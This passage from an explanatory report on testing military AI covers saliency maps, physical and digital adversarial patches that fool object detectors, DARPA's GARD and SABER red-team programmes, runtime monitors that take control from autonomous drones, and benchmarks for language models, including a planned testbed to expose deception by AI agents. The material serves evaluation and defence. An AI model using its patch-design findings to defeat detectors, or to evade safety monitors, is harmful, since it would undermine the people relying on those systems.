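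*Explaining Object Detectors via Collective Contribution of Pixels* (2024) describes a detector that labelled a horse as a bird. A map of the pixels that contributed to the label highlighted the horse's body and a tree outside the bounding box, so the detector may have associated trees with birds. Testers can check this hypothesis by editing out the tree and running the detector again. If the brigade's maps highlighted tracks in the snow beside the tanks, testers could add tracks to images of empty fields and see whether the model marked a tank.

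These methods are slow. If each map takes 1,000 runs and the computer does 50 runs a second, mapping 5,000 images would take about 28 hours, but mapping 400 false marks would take a little over two. Mapping only the mistakes is usually enough for an overnight run. Calderón-Peña, Chockler and Kelly (2024), in *Real-Time Incremental Explanations for Object Detectors in Autonomous Driving*, produced maps of similar quality about 100 times faster by transforming existing maps.

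### Writing the report and applying the gates

A JATIC tool called Gradient turns results into standard PowerPoint reports. The report should identify the versions of the model, data, wrappers and test tools, because a change in any of them can change the score. It should also give margins of error. For the brigade, the last page might look like this, with each gate applied to the unfavourable end of the margin:

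| Measure | Gate | Result | Unfavourable end | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall, weighted for the brigade's area | At least 92% | 94.5% | 93.0% | Pass |
| Recall in the worst terrain | At least 85% | 90% | 87% | Pass |
| False marks per flight hour | At most 6 | 4.8 | 5.6 | Pass |
| Recall with two pixels of blur | At least 85% | 81% | 79% | Back to the engineers |
| Recall with a digital patch on the vehicle | At least 75%, or a field trial | 38% | 34% | Red team prints the patch |

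The model passes on clean images but still goes back to its developers. Snowy woodland has no separate pass/fail threshold, so the test lead has to decide whether to wait for more footage.

The CDAO warned testers that their first choice of measures "will not be the correct metrics for the system". That seems to conflict with the rule that a programme should set its criteria in advance. The brigade can follow both by changing a measure for the next run and recording the reason, without changing the current run's verdict.

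### Which tools are available

| Tool | Job | Developer | Public in 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAITE | Common interface | MIT | Yes |
| Dataset analysis library | Comparing datasets | ARiA | Unclear |
| Terminus and RealLabel | Dividing data, finding label errors | MORSE Corp | Unclear |
| NRTK | Degrading images | Kitware | Yes |
| HEART | Attacks and defences | IBM | Yes |
| XAITK | Saliency maps | Kitware | Yes |
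| Gradient | Reports | MORSE Corp | Unclear |
| RAVEN | Platform that runs the other tools | CDAO | Unclear |

RAVEN is for organisations without their own machine-learning platform. It combines open-source software that schedules tests, stores models and data, displays results and allocates graphics processors. A unit could install it in a commercial cloud or on its own computers. The CDAO recommended the separate JATIC libraries for organisations that already had a commercial platform such as Databricks or Amazon's SageMaker. Those platforms can run a test plan whenever a new model arrives and keep the history, while the JATIC libraries supply tests designed for military use.

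Confirming that a tool is public is easier than confirming that anyone still maintains it. CDAO's *Testing and Evaluation* page still listed JATIC as a resource in March 2026, and HEART's documentation was online in July. MAITE had reached version 0.7.1 and HEART version 0.5.0. Kitware described a one-year, $2.2 million award to keep developing its two toolkits, but that doesn't guarantee support into late 2026. In early 2024 the CDAO gave access to the full set of current tools only to people with military, government or federally funded research centre email addresses. The brigade should keep a copy of every tool it uses, so it can repeat a test if the developer stops work.

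*Development of an Artificial Intelligence (AI) Test Harness* (Freeman, Adams and colleagues, 2024) describes another test harness, which Virginia Tech developed for the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation. The team designed a general framework and a simple prototype, then applied the framework to models that classify radio signals and to language models. They also released a program that generates artificial radio signals for training and testing. The project was research into what a harness for several kinds of AI would need, while JATIC is further along as a set of tools for images.

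Freeman and colleagues concluded that building a test harness for standard classifiers is fairly straightforward software engineering, helped by widely available open-source tools. They thought testing whole systems, which interact with people and other AI, needs more research. The brigade's overnight run was the simpler kind of testing.

### How well digital attacks predict physical ones

The red team still has to find out whether the patch that cut recall to 38 per cent works outdoors. A printer may not reproduce its colours, and the drone's camera will capture it at an angle, in changing light, and perhaps with a fold in it.

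Braunegg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2019), in *APRICOT*, tested this for the research organisation MITRE. They designed 60 patches to make three detectors report objects that weren't there. Twenty volunteers photographed printed copies in public places, producing 1,011 photographs. The table shows the share of patches in the images that caused any false detection:

| Detector | Patch inserted by software | Printed patch |
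|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 77% | 38% |
| RetinaNet | 76% | 31% |
| SSD | 65% | 17% |

The printed patches worked between a quarter and half as often as the digital ones. Part of the difference probably comes from size, because the digital patches covered 5 to 25 per cent of the image, while the printed ones typically covered about 2 per cent. The digital test still ranked the three detectors in the right order. It was much harder to make a detector report the particular object the attacker wanted, and the printed patches succeeded only 2 to 11 per cent of the time.

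The results for aerial images are more complicated. Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, compared a patch on a car's roof with strips laid on the ground around the car. They credit a 2022 study by Du and colleagues for their table of physical results, which covers two parked cars in sunlight. The figures below show roughly how much of the detector's confidence remained, so lower numbers mean a stronger attack.

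| Patch | Digital test | Printed patch |
|---|---|---|
| On the roof | 27% | 25% and 29% |
| Around the car | 14% | 43% and 75% |

The digital test accurately predicted how well the roof patch would work in the physical test, but not how well the ground strips would. Woo and Lee suggest that the strips depend on their exact position relative to the car, which small placement errors and changes in viewpoint disturb, whereas a roof patch moves with the car. A red team that had time to print only one design and relied on the digital test to choose it would have printed the less effective one.

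Another measure might have led to the correct choice. In the same digital test, the roof patch reduced mean average precision from 56 to 6.0 per cent and the strips reduced it to 7.5 per cent, so by that measure the roof patch was already slightly stronger. The choice of measure also affects a second finding. Woo and Lee conclude that simulating weather while designing a patch doesn't improve the attack, because patches designed this way reduced confidence less. But they reduced mean average precision more in all three layouts tested.

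A patch with a random pattern is a useful control. On the roof, it cut mean average precision from 56 to 20 per cent, which is most of the drop that the designed patch caused. An enemy with no knowledge of the model might therefore get much of the same effect from a painted tarpaulin. The study used YOLOv3, an old detector, and only a few civilian cars, so the brigade shouldn't rely on its numbers. The brigade should include a random-pattern patch in its own tests, print several designs, and not take a good score in a digital attack test as assurance that the model will work in the field.

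### From GARD to SABER

DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, ran a programme called Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD) that developed or improved several tools for testing attacks. To explain why it created the programme, DARPA (2019) cited an experiment in which altered markings led a model to read a stop sign as a 45 mph speed limit. Defences at the time protected against specific, known attacks, and GARD aimed to develop defences that would work against broad categories of attack.

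According to DARPA's *GARD* page, the programme's public products include Armory, a testbed for repeatable tests of defences, and the APRICOT photographs. GARD researchers also worked to improve the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, the library on which IBM built HEART. The toolbox originated outside the programme (DARPA, 2021). DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024) reported that DARPA had passed some of the tools to the CDAO. The Pentagon requested $10 million for GARD in fiscal 2024 and nothing for 2025, as the work was ending.

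GARD did not settle whether attacks that exploit a model's particular weaknesses work in the field. According to DARPA's *SABER* page, nobody has practically demonstrated such attacks in operational settings, and the security risks of AI on the battlefield remain "largely unknown". The doubt is specific to these attacks, since ordinary camouflage already defeats automatic targeting in Ukraine. SABER (Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness) is meant to build a red team that can try them on real equipment, combined with hacking and electronic warfare.

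Bastian (2025), in *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*, set out a 24-month plan with two exercises of nine months each. In the first, the red team tries to slow down a self-driving ground vehicle by corrupting what it perceives. In the second, it tries to make an autonomous drone fail its mission. The plan scores the red team's effectiveness as

*R* = 1 ÷ (θ<sub>P</sub>*P* + θ<sub>T</sub>*T* + θ<sub>C</sub>*C*)

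Here *P* is the system's performance under attack divided by its normal performance, *T* and *C* are the time and cost of the attack on a common scale, and the θs are weights that add up to one. If a vehicle under attack keeps 25 per cent of its speed, with *T* at 0.55 and *C* at 0.40, equal weights give an *R* of 2.5. If the red team later finds a quicker and cheaper attack, with *T* at 0.30 and *C* at 0.20, but the vehicle keeps 40 per cent of its speed, *R* rises to 3.3. This exceeds the plan's target of a 20 per cent improvement by the third experiment even though the attack does less harm, so a commander would want to see *P* separately.

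DARPA awarded BAE Systems a $3,888,370 contract on 1 February 2026, according to SAM Daily's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2026). Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026) reported that more contracts might follow. If the 24 months began with that award, the programme will end in early 2028. By early December 2026, DARPA did not appear to have published results from either exercise.

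## Testing autonomous vehicles and weapons in simulation and live trials

An autonomous vehicle's actions change what its sensors record next. If a drone turns the wrong way, its later images will differ from those it would have taken on the right course. Testers therefore can't evaluate an autonomous system on stored footage alone. They also need to run it in a simulator or a live trial, where its actions affect what it senses.

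Suppose the brigade buys software that flies its drone on a search without a pilot. A village lies beyond one edge of the search area, so the drone must turn back before crossing a boundary. The brigade requires a crossing rate below 0.5 per cent, or one sortie in 200.

### From simulation to the range

Test teams usually start with software-in-the-loop simulation. The flight software runs on ordinary computers, while a simulator supplies its sensor readings and calculates how the aircraft responds to its commands. If the simulator runs 50 times faster than real time, a ten-minute sortie takes 12 seconds, and 100 computers can complete 300,000 sorties in a ten-hour night. By comparison, the Air Force's test wing at Edwards Air Force Base flies about 1,900 test missions a year, according to the National Academies. But the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous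 Systems Guidebook* (2025) warns that some decision software runs properly only in real time, and speeding it up can make the results less realistic.

In hardware-in-the-loop testing, a drone's own computer runs the software while a simulator feeds it artificial sensor signals. This can reveal delays that don't appear on a faster computer. If the software chooses a turn in 40 milliseconds on a desktop computer but takes 300 on the drone's, a drone flying at 20 metres a second will travel about five metres further before it turns than it did in the desktop test. These tests run in real time, so one test rig can complete only 60 ten-minute sorties in a ten-hour night.

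The next step mixes real and simulated participants, which the guidebook calls live, virtual and constructive testing. Live means real equipment in a real place, virtual means real people operating simulated equipment, and constructive means software simulates both the people and the equipment. The brigade could fly one real drone over a field while a soldier at a simulator controls a second and software generates 20 enemy vehicles. It would get a large exercise for the cost of one flight. But the real drone's camera can't see simulated vehicles, so the simulator has to send the drone their positions or insert them into its video. Connecting the parts can also introduce errors. For example, the game engines Unity and Unreal handle rotation differently, so a connection that doesn't account for this could make a simulated drone bank the wrong way.

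Range trials expose the complete system to real wind, dust and radio interference. They can reveal problems that nobody thought to simulate, but they are slow, and testers may wait weeks for the weather they need.

| Stage | Good evidence about | Weak evidence about |
|---|---|---|
| Software simulation | Decisions in a very large number of conditions | Timing, real sensors, and anything the models leave out |
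| Real hardware connected to a simulator | Delays and crashes on the real computer | Flight in real air |
| Mixed live and simulated exercise | Data links and coordination among many participants | Whether real sensors would find the simulated participants |
| Range trial | The complete system in the conditions flown | Rare conditions and low failure rates |

Teams can also try the software on a cheaper or better-understood aircraft first. The guidebook suggests moving from simulated physics to a small drone such as the TigerShark, then to the X-62A, an F-16 that the Air Force modified so that AI can fly it, and finally to the intended aircraft. A substitute may handle differently from the final aircraft, and a small one may have no room for a powerful computer. DARPA skipped the small aircraft in its Air Combat Evolution (ACE) programme and went directly to the X-62A. This saved a year or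 more, according to the programme manager quoted in DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023).

### Searching for failures

The brigade can't simulate every combination of wind, speed and sensor fault, so its testers use software to look for the dangerous ones. They first choose the parameters and their ranges, such as wind of up to 15 metres a second from any direction and a GPS delay of up to two seconds. They then define a failure measure, here the smallest distance between the drone and the boundary during the sortie, which is negative if the drone crosses it. A distance is more useful than a pass or fail because it distinguishes a drone that stopped two metres short from one that stopped 50 metres short, and the conditions of the two-metre sortie are a good place to look for a failure.

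An optimiser might begin with 200 random sorties. It fits a statistical model that predicts the distance from the parameters, then simulates the conditions where the predicted distance is smallest or the prediction is most uncertain. After each batch, it refits the model and selects new conditions. If it selected only the conditions with the smallest predicted distance, it could keep finding one kind of failure and miss the others.

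Boundary-search tools look for conditions where the outcome changes fastest, for example where slightly more wind turns a safe return into a crossing. The guidebook recommends live tests under these conditions and lists several tools, including the Range Adversarial Planning Tool. It also describes automatic domain randomisation, which randomly varies the weather, terrain, sensor noise and other settings within ranges that testers choose. Random variation can find failures in conditions that an optimiser would not search, but most of its runs test easy conditions. Developers also use it for training. If the supplier trained the drone's software in the same simulator that the brigade uses for testing, a good score may only show that the software has adapted to that simulator's flaws.

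Suppose the search simulates 2,000 sorties and finds 420 crossings. These are not 420 separate problems. Software can group crossings that have similar conditions and flight paths, and testers then examine a few from each group:

- 310 happen in a strong tailwind.
- 95 happen when the GPS delay exceeds 1.2 seconds.
- In the other 15, the simulated drone flies through a hillside, which is a fault in the simulator.

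To confirm a cause, testers change one condition and rerun the sorties. If 300 of the 310 tailwind crossings disappear when testers remove the wind, the wind was almost certainly part of the cause. The guidebook also recommends "cognitive instrumentation", which records what the software perceived and decided at each moment. The records might show that the software had the correct position but braked too late, or that it had the wrong position. Engineers would repair these faults in different parts of the system.

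### Estimating the failure rate in use

The drone crossed the boundary in 21 per cent of the search's runs. This figure does not estimate how often the drone will cross it in use, because the optimiser was searching for failures, and a better optimiser would have found more of them with the same drone.

Importance sampling can give a proper estimate. As with the netted vehicles in snow, testers oversample the dangerous conditions and then correct for it, here by giving each run a weight:

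weight = probability of the conditions in use ÷ probability of the conditions in the test

The estimated failure rate is the sum of the weights of the failed runs, divided by the total number of runs.

Say weather records show that the drone will have a tailwind of at least 12 metres a second on 1 per cent of sorties. Testers simulate 10,000 sorties and give half of them such a tailwind. The windy runs have a weight of 0.01 ÷ 0.5 = 0.02, and the others have a weight of 0.99 ÷ 0.5 = 1.98. The drone crosses the boundary in 1,500 of the 5,000 windy runs and in one of the others:

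(1,500 × 0.02 + 1 × 1.98) ÷ 10,000 = 0.32 per cent

The unweighted rate would have been 15 per cent. An ordinary random sample of 10,000 sorties would also give an estimate of about 0.32 per cent, but with a margin of error of 0.11 percentage points instead of roughly 0.04.

Testers can weight test results by condition only if they know how often each condition occurs. Weather records provide those frequencies for wind, but nobody has similar records of how often a future enemy will jam GPS. Testers can instead report separate failure rates with and without jamming, and let the commander judge how likely jamming is.

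Every condition that could cause a failure needs some chance of appearing in the sample. An optimiser that concentrated on tailwinds and stopped simulating GPS delays would break this rule. Testers should therefore use the optimiser's search to learn which conditions are dangerous, then fix the sampling probabilities and simulate a new set of sorties.

### Checking the simulator against live flights

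The estimate of 0.32 per cent meets the brigade's requirement, but it describes a simulated drone. To check the simulator, the brigade flies 20 live sorties in each of five conditions. The testers put the boundary in the middle of an empty range, where crossing it is harmless. They freeze the simulator before the first flight and agree that it will fail the check if its average error exceeds five metres in any condition. After the flights, they run the simulator with the wind they measured on the day, so that they don't mistake a change in the weather for a fault in the simulator.

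| Condition | Predicted average distance from the boundary | Observed average | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | 42 m | 41 m | −1 m |
| Headwind of 12 m/s | 58 m | 59 m | +1 m |
| Tailwind of 6 m/s | 29 m | 25 m | −4 m |
| Tailwind of 12 m/s | 12 m | 2 m | −10 m |
| Calm, GPS delayed by one second | 22 m | 21 m | −1 m |

The simulator overestimates the drone's margin by only three metres on average, but by ten metres in the strong tailwind, where the drone has little room to spare. It predicted one or two crossings in the 20 tailwind sorties, but the real drone crossed eight times. The flight logs show that the real drone slows less sharply with the wind behind it than the simulated one does.

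When engineers correct the simulator and repeat the 10,000 sorties, the drone crosses in 3,000 of the windy runs instead of 1,500. The estimated failure rate rises to 0.62 per cent, and the drone no longer meets the requirement.

The brigade has to check the corrected simulator against new flights, because the engineers adjusted it to fit the old ones. Flights at 12 metres a second also provide little evidence of the simulator's accuracy at 15.

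The drone may still be useful in lighter winds, where it crossed the boundary only once in 5,000 simulated sorties. The guidebook supports approving a system for some tasks before others, much as human trainees qualify in stages. The brigade could allow searches without a pilot only when the wind is well below 12 metres a second, and extend the approval if the supplier fixes the braking.

### Enforcing safety limits while the system runs

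During live trials, testers are still learning how the software behaves, so they need a separate safeguard to keep the drone from hurting anyone. In runtime assurance, a simple program monitors the aircraft and can take control away from the AI. The guidebook describes it as a deterministic "wrapper" around the system, meaning the same inputs always produce the same response. It is much easier to verify than an AI model, and it can protect tests of any algorithm that connects to it properly. The F-16 already has such a system, which steers away from an impending collision if the pilot doesn't. It has saved several lives, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*.

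For the brigade's boundary, the monitor would repeatedly calculate how far the drone would travel before it could stop. If *v* is its speed over the ground, *t* the delay before it starts braking, and *a* its deceleration, the distance is

*d* = *vt* + *v*² ÷ 2*a*

At 20 metres a second, with a delay of half a second and a deceleration of 4 metres per second squared, the drone needs 60 metres to stop. A tailwind of 12 metres a second raises its ground speed to 32 metres a second and its stopping distance to 144 metres. The monitor takes over when the drone's distance to the boundary falls to the stopping distance plus a safety margin. A monitor with a fixed limit of 80 metres would work on a calm day but take over too late in a strong tailwind.

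Most safety limits are harder to write down. The guidebook calls it a significant challenge to define a boundary that involves many quantities and to check it in real time. A hovering drone can usually stop safely, but a fixed-wing aircraft can't stop in the air and needs a safe manoeuvre instead. The monitor that checks the boundary also uses computing power and needs its own tests. If it relies on the same GPS receiver as the AI, one false position can cause both to fail.

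Testers should count the monitor's interventions as well as the crossings. If the monitor takes over on 30 of 200 sorties and the drone never crosses, the drone and monitor have worked well together, but the AI alone would probably have crossed on some of those 30. The result therefore wouldn't support fielding the drone without the monitor.

Range staff also have to plan for a drone that stops responding to commands. With ten minutes of battery left and a speed of 20 metres a second, it could fly 12 kilometres. If a separate radio link could cut its motors within two seconds, the drone would travel 40 metres before they stopped and, from a height of 300 metres, about 160 metres more as it fell, ignoring wind and air resistance. The staff could then clear people from a few hundred metres around the flight path instead of many kilometres.

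### AI pilots on the X-62A

ACE is the best-known attempt to take AI from a simulator to a fighter aircraft. In August 2020 an AI beat an experienced F-16 pilot in a simulated dogfight. But Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that the programme's early simulations had no rules to stop the AI from overloading the aircraft's structure. Some of the AI's simulated victories may therefore have depended on turns that would break a real F-16. The team added such rules before the live flights.

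*Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that teams used software simulation, hardware-in-the-loop tests and constructive models before flying. Software from four developers then flew the X-62A in December 2022 against simulated opponents, with a safety pilot on board. DARPA reported no major problems but "some differences" from the simulated results, and did not say how large they were.

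In September 2023 the AI flew against an F-16 with a human pilot. The testers started with defensive manoeuvres and built up to head-on encounters in which the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour (Kohler, 2024, *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*). If that was their closing speed, they were little more than a second from a collision. A safety pilot could hardly react in that time, so the testers needed to establish that the AI behaved safely before the aircraft flew so close. The pilots never had to disengage the AI during the dogfights.

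Kohler counts more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software across 21 test flights, or nearly 5,000 lines a flight. Air & Space Forces Magazine places 21 flights before the dogfights began, so the total number of flights may be higher. It also reports that pilots never had to take control from the AI on those flights. By the zero-failure formula, 21 such flights would show only that pilots need to take over on fewer than about 13 per cent of flights, and even that assumes the software stayed the same, when in fact it changed a great deal. The results of the dogfights are secret, so almost all the public evidence is about how safely the AI flies rather than how well it fights.

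In 2025, the Test Pilot School and Lockheed Martin tested AI on a narrower task, missile avoidance, in a project called Have Remy. According to Aerospace America, they wanted to find out whether an AI could learn in simplified, randomised simulations and then use those skills in the air. Lockheed Martin's *Flying Tactical AI From Classroom to Cockpit* reports over 100 test points and describes the transfer as a success. The company also says that its engineers recreated the AI's live behaviour in simulation and could develop and test updates within hours. If so, they can repeat a failure from a flight as often as they need to, which is rarely possible in the air.

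As of 2025, the X-62A's tests lacked real sensors, contested environments and uncooperative opponents, according to *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning*. The school tested a real sensor in April 2026, when an AI used live infrared data to intercept a real aircraft, according to Kohler's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*. The school also tested rules that stop an AI from exceeding limits set by its users. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) reports 27 AI-controlled intercepts of a T-38 jet over eight flights, but not how many attempts failed. Neither account mentions jamming or a target that tried to escape.

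### Uncrewed combat aircraft

Research on AI for long-range air combat still focuses mostly on one-against-one engagements, according to *Integrating Simulation and Machine Learning for Autonomous Aerial Combat Agents* (2026). The US Air Force, however, wants its Collaborative Combat Aircraft, a new class of uncrewed jets, to fly in teams with crewed fighters. It is testing prototypes from General Atomics (the YFQ-42A) and Anduril (the YFQ-44A).

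A YFQ-42A crashed shortly after take-off on 6 April 2026, and the Air Force paused flights of the type until 21 May. A safety review found that the autopilot had miscalculated the aircraft's weight and centre of gravity (General Atomics, *YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing*, 2026). General Atomics' president said the company had flown close to 700,000 sorties with its standard autopilot but only about 43 flights with the new one, which it had developed for hard manoeuvres (Trimble, *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap*, 2026).

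The crash shows why testers need to check basic flight control as well as an AI's tactics, since a flight control error can destroy the aircraft before its tactics matter. A simulation can fail to reveal such an error if the simulator and the autopilot take the aircraft's weight from the same file, because both will use the same wrong figure. Testers can guard against this by giving the simulated aircraft a different weight from the one the autopilot uses.

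In 2026 a YFQ-44A fired a real AIM-120 air-to-air missile at a digital target over the Mojave Desert. According to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program*, testers had first carried inert missiles to check the aircraft's handling, then tested the data link between aircraft and weapon. The launch gave them real data for checking their digital models, but it could not show whether the missile would hit a physical target. In an earlier Australian test, Boeing's MQ-28 Ghost Bat destroyed a fighter-class target drone with an AIM-120 while working with two crewed aircraft, as ASDNews reported in *Boeing, RAAF Achieve CCA Missile Fire from MQ-28 Ghost Bat* (2025). The YFQ-42 has since launched an AIM-120 from its internal bay, according to Singsit's *YFQ-42 CCA launches AIM-120 from internal bay* (2026).

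The U.S. Air Force says that a human operator decides on every weapon release, and that the aircraft can then carry out the launch sequence by itself within limits the pilot sets. Testers therefore have to check that it never fires without an order. They must also check what it does if the situation changes between the order and the launch, for instance if a friendly aircraft flies into the line of fire.

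Pilots have begun to direct uncrewed aircraft from their own cockpits. An F-22 pilot gave high-level directions to an FQ-44 (Stassis, 2026, *US Air Force F-22 pilot controls unmanned FQ-44 in flight*). In an earlier exercise, the pilots of an F-16C and an F-15E each controlled two XQ-58A Valkyries (Hodges, *Air Force advances human-machine teaming with autonomous collaborative platforms*). These demonstrations show that the control links can work, but not how often they fail or how they perform under jamming.

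Larger exercises could provide some of that evidence. MeriTalk's *Air Force Tests Collaborative Combat Aircraft in Operational Exercise* reports that operational testers observed one at Creech Air Force Base under a new rapid process. Their commander said that exercises run by combat units can supply data for fielding decisions "well ahead of the normal process". Operators would then find problems while engineers can still fix them cheaply. But a unit has its own aims for an exercise, so testers may not be able to repeat a condition or stop to investigate a failure. In September 2026 the Air Force announced that its uncrewed fighters would join their first large-scale exercise, Emerald Flag (Trevithick, 2026, *USAF's Fighter Drones To Make Debut In A Large Scale Exercise*). The Air Force did not appear to have published any results by early December.

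## Testing language models for military use

Software can test an image recogniser by comparing the boxes it draws around objects with the correct ones. This kind of comparison is harder for a language model's prose, because two very different answers can both be good. Testers therefore have to decide what a good answer contains, then find a way to mark thousands of answers.

On 31 August 2026 the Pentagon added ChatGPT and Grok to GenAI.mil, its generative AI portal, which already offered Gemini and is open to more than 3 million people (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*). ChatGPT is meant for unclassified documents in planning, policy, logistics and administration. Suppose the brigade's planners want such a model to read an operation's orders and reports and draft a mission analysis, the document that sets out the tasks, limits, risks and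 unknowns before anyone proposes a plan.

### Why general benchmarks are a poor guide to staff work

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. General benchmarks mostly use tasks whose results anyone can check, such as answering exam questions or fixing software bugs. A high score shows that a model has broad knowledge and reasons well. Military planners also need to know whether the model will notice when two reports conflict or when a report is unconfirmed.

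Military questions can also have wrong answers that sound right. *SALUTE* (2026), a defence benchmark, includes a question about why a unit might delay setting up survey control points while GPS is working. Two general models chose a plausible but overgeneralised reason, and a model adapted to defence texts chose the correct one. The general models were small and old, so current ones may well do better.

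Safety benchmarks have a similar gap. *ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and Zhang, 2026) tests models with 519 prompts based on the law of war, rules of engagement and American military ethics rules, because earlier safety tests cover general social risks instead. It reports "critical gaps" across 21 commercial models. A civilian test may even reward the wrong behaviour, such as refusing to discuss explosives, which would be a fault in a tool for engineers who clear mines.

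A 2025 policy memo from the Federation of American Scientists, *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking*, found that the Pentagon had no standard safety benchmarks for AI and urged it to design them for particular missions.

### Building a mission benchmark

The brigade could start from a log of what its staff ask for. If 400 requests consist of 240 summaries, 150 drafts of routine orders and ten mission analyses, a random sample of 40 would contain only about one mission analysis, even though errors in mission analyses could do the most harm. The testers should oversample the rare, important tasks and weight the results afterwards, as they did for netted vehicles in snow.

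Two experts can independently write the reference answer to a question about doctrine and settle any differences, but a mission analysis has no single correct version. *MA-Bench*, by Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues at Scale AI and Data Machines (2026), therefore replaces the reference answer with a list of requirements. Planning experts wrote ten fictional crises, each with ten to twelve documents, and a total of 1,257 pass-or-fail items. Each item covers one point that a grader can check without opening the documents. In a crisis over Cuba, for example, the brief passes one item if it recognises the tension between protecting civilians now and a separate order to plan for regime change.

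The items have weights. Meeting a requirement earns 9, 5 or 2 points depending on its importance, and making one of the listed mistakes costs 5 or 9. The score is

(points earned − points lost) ÷ all the points available

For example, a short list might have four requirements worth 9, 5, 5 and 2 points, or 21 in total. A brief that meets every requirement except one worth 5 points scores 16 ÷ 21, or 0.76. If it also presents an unconfirmed report as fact, it loses another 5 points and scores 11 ÷ 21, or 0.52.

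The best of 20 models, Muse Spark 1.3, got 62 per cent of the items right and scored 0.57. Across all the main runs, models met 58 per cent of the requirements that a single document stated, 49 per cent of those that combined several facts, and 33 per cent of those that called for a judgment no document contained. At least 60 per cent of the failures were omissions, so a planner who checked a model's brief for incorrect statements would miss most of its faults.

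Because omissions dominate, a scoring rule like this rewards long answers. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues therefore capped briefs at 3,000 words. The rank correlation between length and score was 0.70 without the cap and 0.26 with it.

The team also kept all scenario text off the internet until it had run the tests, and withheld from the models any documents that would have given away the finished analysis. But it has since published everything so that others can repeat the work, and future models may train on it. The brigade should write its own scenarios and keep some of them for a single final test.

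Each model wrote at least three briefs per scenario, because the same model gives different answers on different runs. Repeats can't replace new scenarios, just as many frames from 100 clips are worth less than 1,000 clips. With ten scenarios, the margin of error was about 0.08, too wide to separate models with similar scores. Halving it would take about 40 scenarios.

Refusals also count when evaluating a model. A content filter cut off nine of Claude Fable 5.1's briefs, all in two of the ten crises. The team graded the fragments as they stood, which is fair because a military staff would have had nothing else to work from.

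Nobody knows how well human planners would score. A mission analysis takes a planning team a week or more, and the experts wrote none for comparison. If the brigade's planners met 65 per cent of the requirements, a model that met 62 per cent would be impressive, but if they met 90 per cent it would not. If the planners wrote briefs for even two or three scenarios, the results would help the brigade set a threshold.

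### MYSTIC DEPOT

In March 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the Pentagon, and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence asked companies to build a common test harness called MYSTIC DEPOT. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon, IC want industry to provide an ‘evaluation harness’* lists its main parts: an interface to the model, an engine that runs the tests, a scoring system, a reporting layer, and continuous monitoring that takes in new models automatically. The harness has to work on unclassified networks, in classified clouds, and on computers cut off from other networks. The Pentagon wants it partly for speed, because it aims to field new models within 30 days of their release.

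The request also covers methods for writing benchmarks. Companies must show how they would identify the abilities a mission needs, break them into measurable tasks, define the scoring and stop suppliers from gaming the results. ExecutiveGov's *DOW, ODNI Seek Proposals for AI Evaluation Harness & Benchmark Framework* adds that baselines should come from open models, which lets anyone rerun them. The defence journalist Michael Peck quotes a further requirement that the harness give "no systemic advantage to particular architectures or vendors".

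The test harness must compare people alone, AI alone, and the two together, because a test of the model alone cannot show whether it helps the people who use it. For example, if a brigade's planners met 70 per cent of the requirements by themselves, the model met 62 per cent by itself, and the planners using the model met 66 per cent, the model would have made the planners' results worse.

Another requirement is a repeatable simulation of networks that are jammed, slow or intermittent. The published descriptions don't include a method, but software placed between the model and its documents could delay or drop connections in the same recorded pattern for every model. The brigade could run 50 tasks with all the documents available, repeat them with a third of the documents missing, and count how many answers include a warning that they are incomplete.

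A unit that loses its connection may have to switch to a smaller model on its own computer, so that model needs its own test results. A model can be compressed by storing each parameter in 4 bits instead of the usual 16, which cuts a model with 8 billion parameters from 16 gigabytes to 4. *WARBENCH* (2026) tested nine models on 136 historical scenarios and found that performance fell severely with this compression, and also when information was missing. Among small models meant for a unit's own computer, the rate of legal violations approached 70 per cent.

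For automated red-teaming, the harness must send models hostile prompts and known attack patterns. Software can repeat these against every new version, but people, including volunteers in crowdsourced exercises, may find attacks that automated tests miss.

Proposals were due by 24 March. By early December neither office appeared to have announced an award or published any results.

Other agencies want related tools. In January the Defense Intelligence Agency's *Artificial Intelligence Test, Evaluation, Verification, and Validation (TEVV) Capability Request for Information* (2026) asked for ideas on automated testing throughout a system's life. In September DARPA invited proposals for a simulated market in which AI agents trade, to expose hidden biases and deception. One agent would stand in for a human user, to show whether the tested AI encourages delusions or erodes discipline. The testbed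 must test models using only queries and outputs, so it would work on those whose suppliers keep the parameters secret. The first phase lasts a year, so there will be no results before late 2027.

### Grading by another model and correcting its errors

Expert planners can't read thousands of briefs whenever a supplier updates its model, so testers commonly use a second language model as the grader. Graders make mistakes, and the mistakes don't cancel out. Say a grader passes 95 per cent of good answers and 30 per cent of bad ones. If 60 per cent of the answers are good, it will pass

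0.60 × 0.95 + 0.40 × 0.30 = 0.69

of them, and the model will appear nine points better than it is.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, correct for this with a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978. Let θ be the true success rate, *p* the share of answers that the grader passes, *q*<sub>1</sub> the share of good answers it passes and *q*<sub>0</sub> the share of bad answers it rejects. Then

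*p* = θ*q*<sub>1</sub> + (1 − θ)(1 − *q*<sub>0</sub>)

and solving for θ gives

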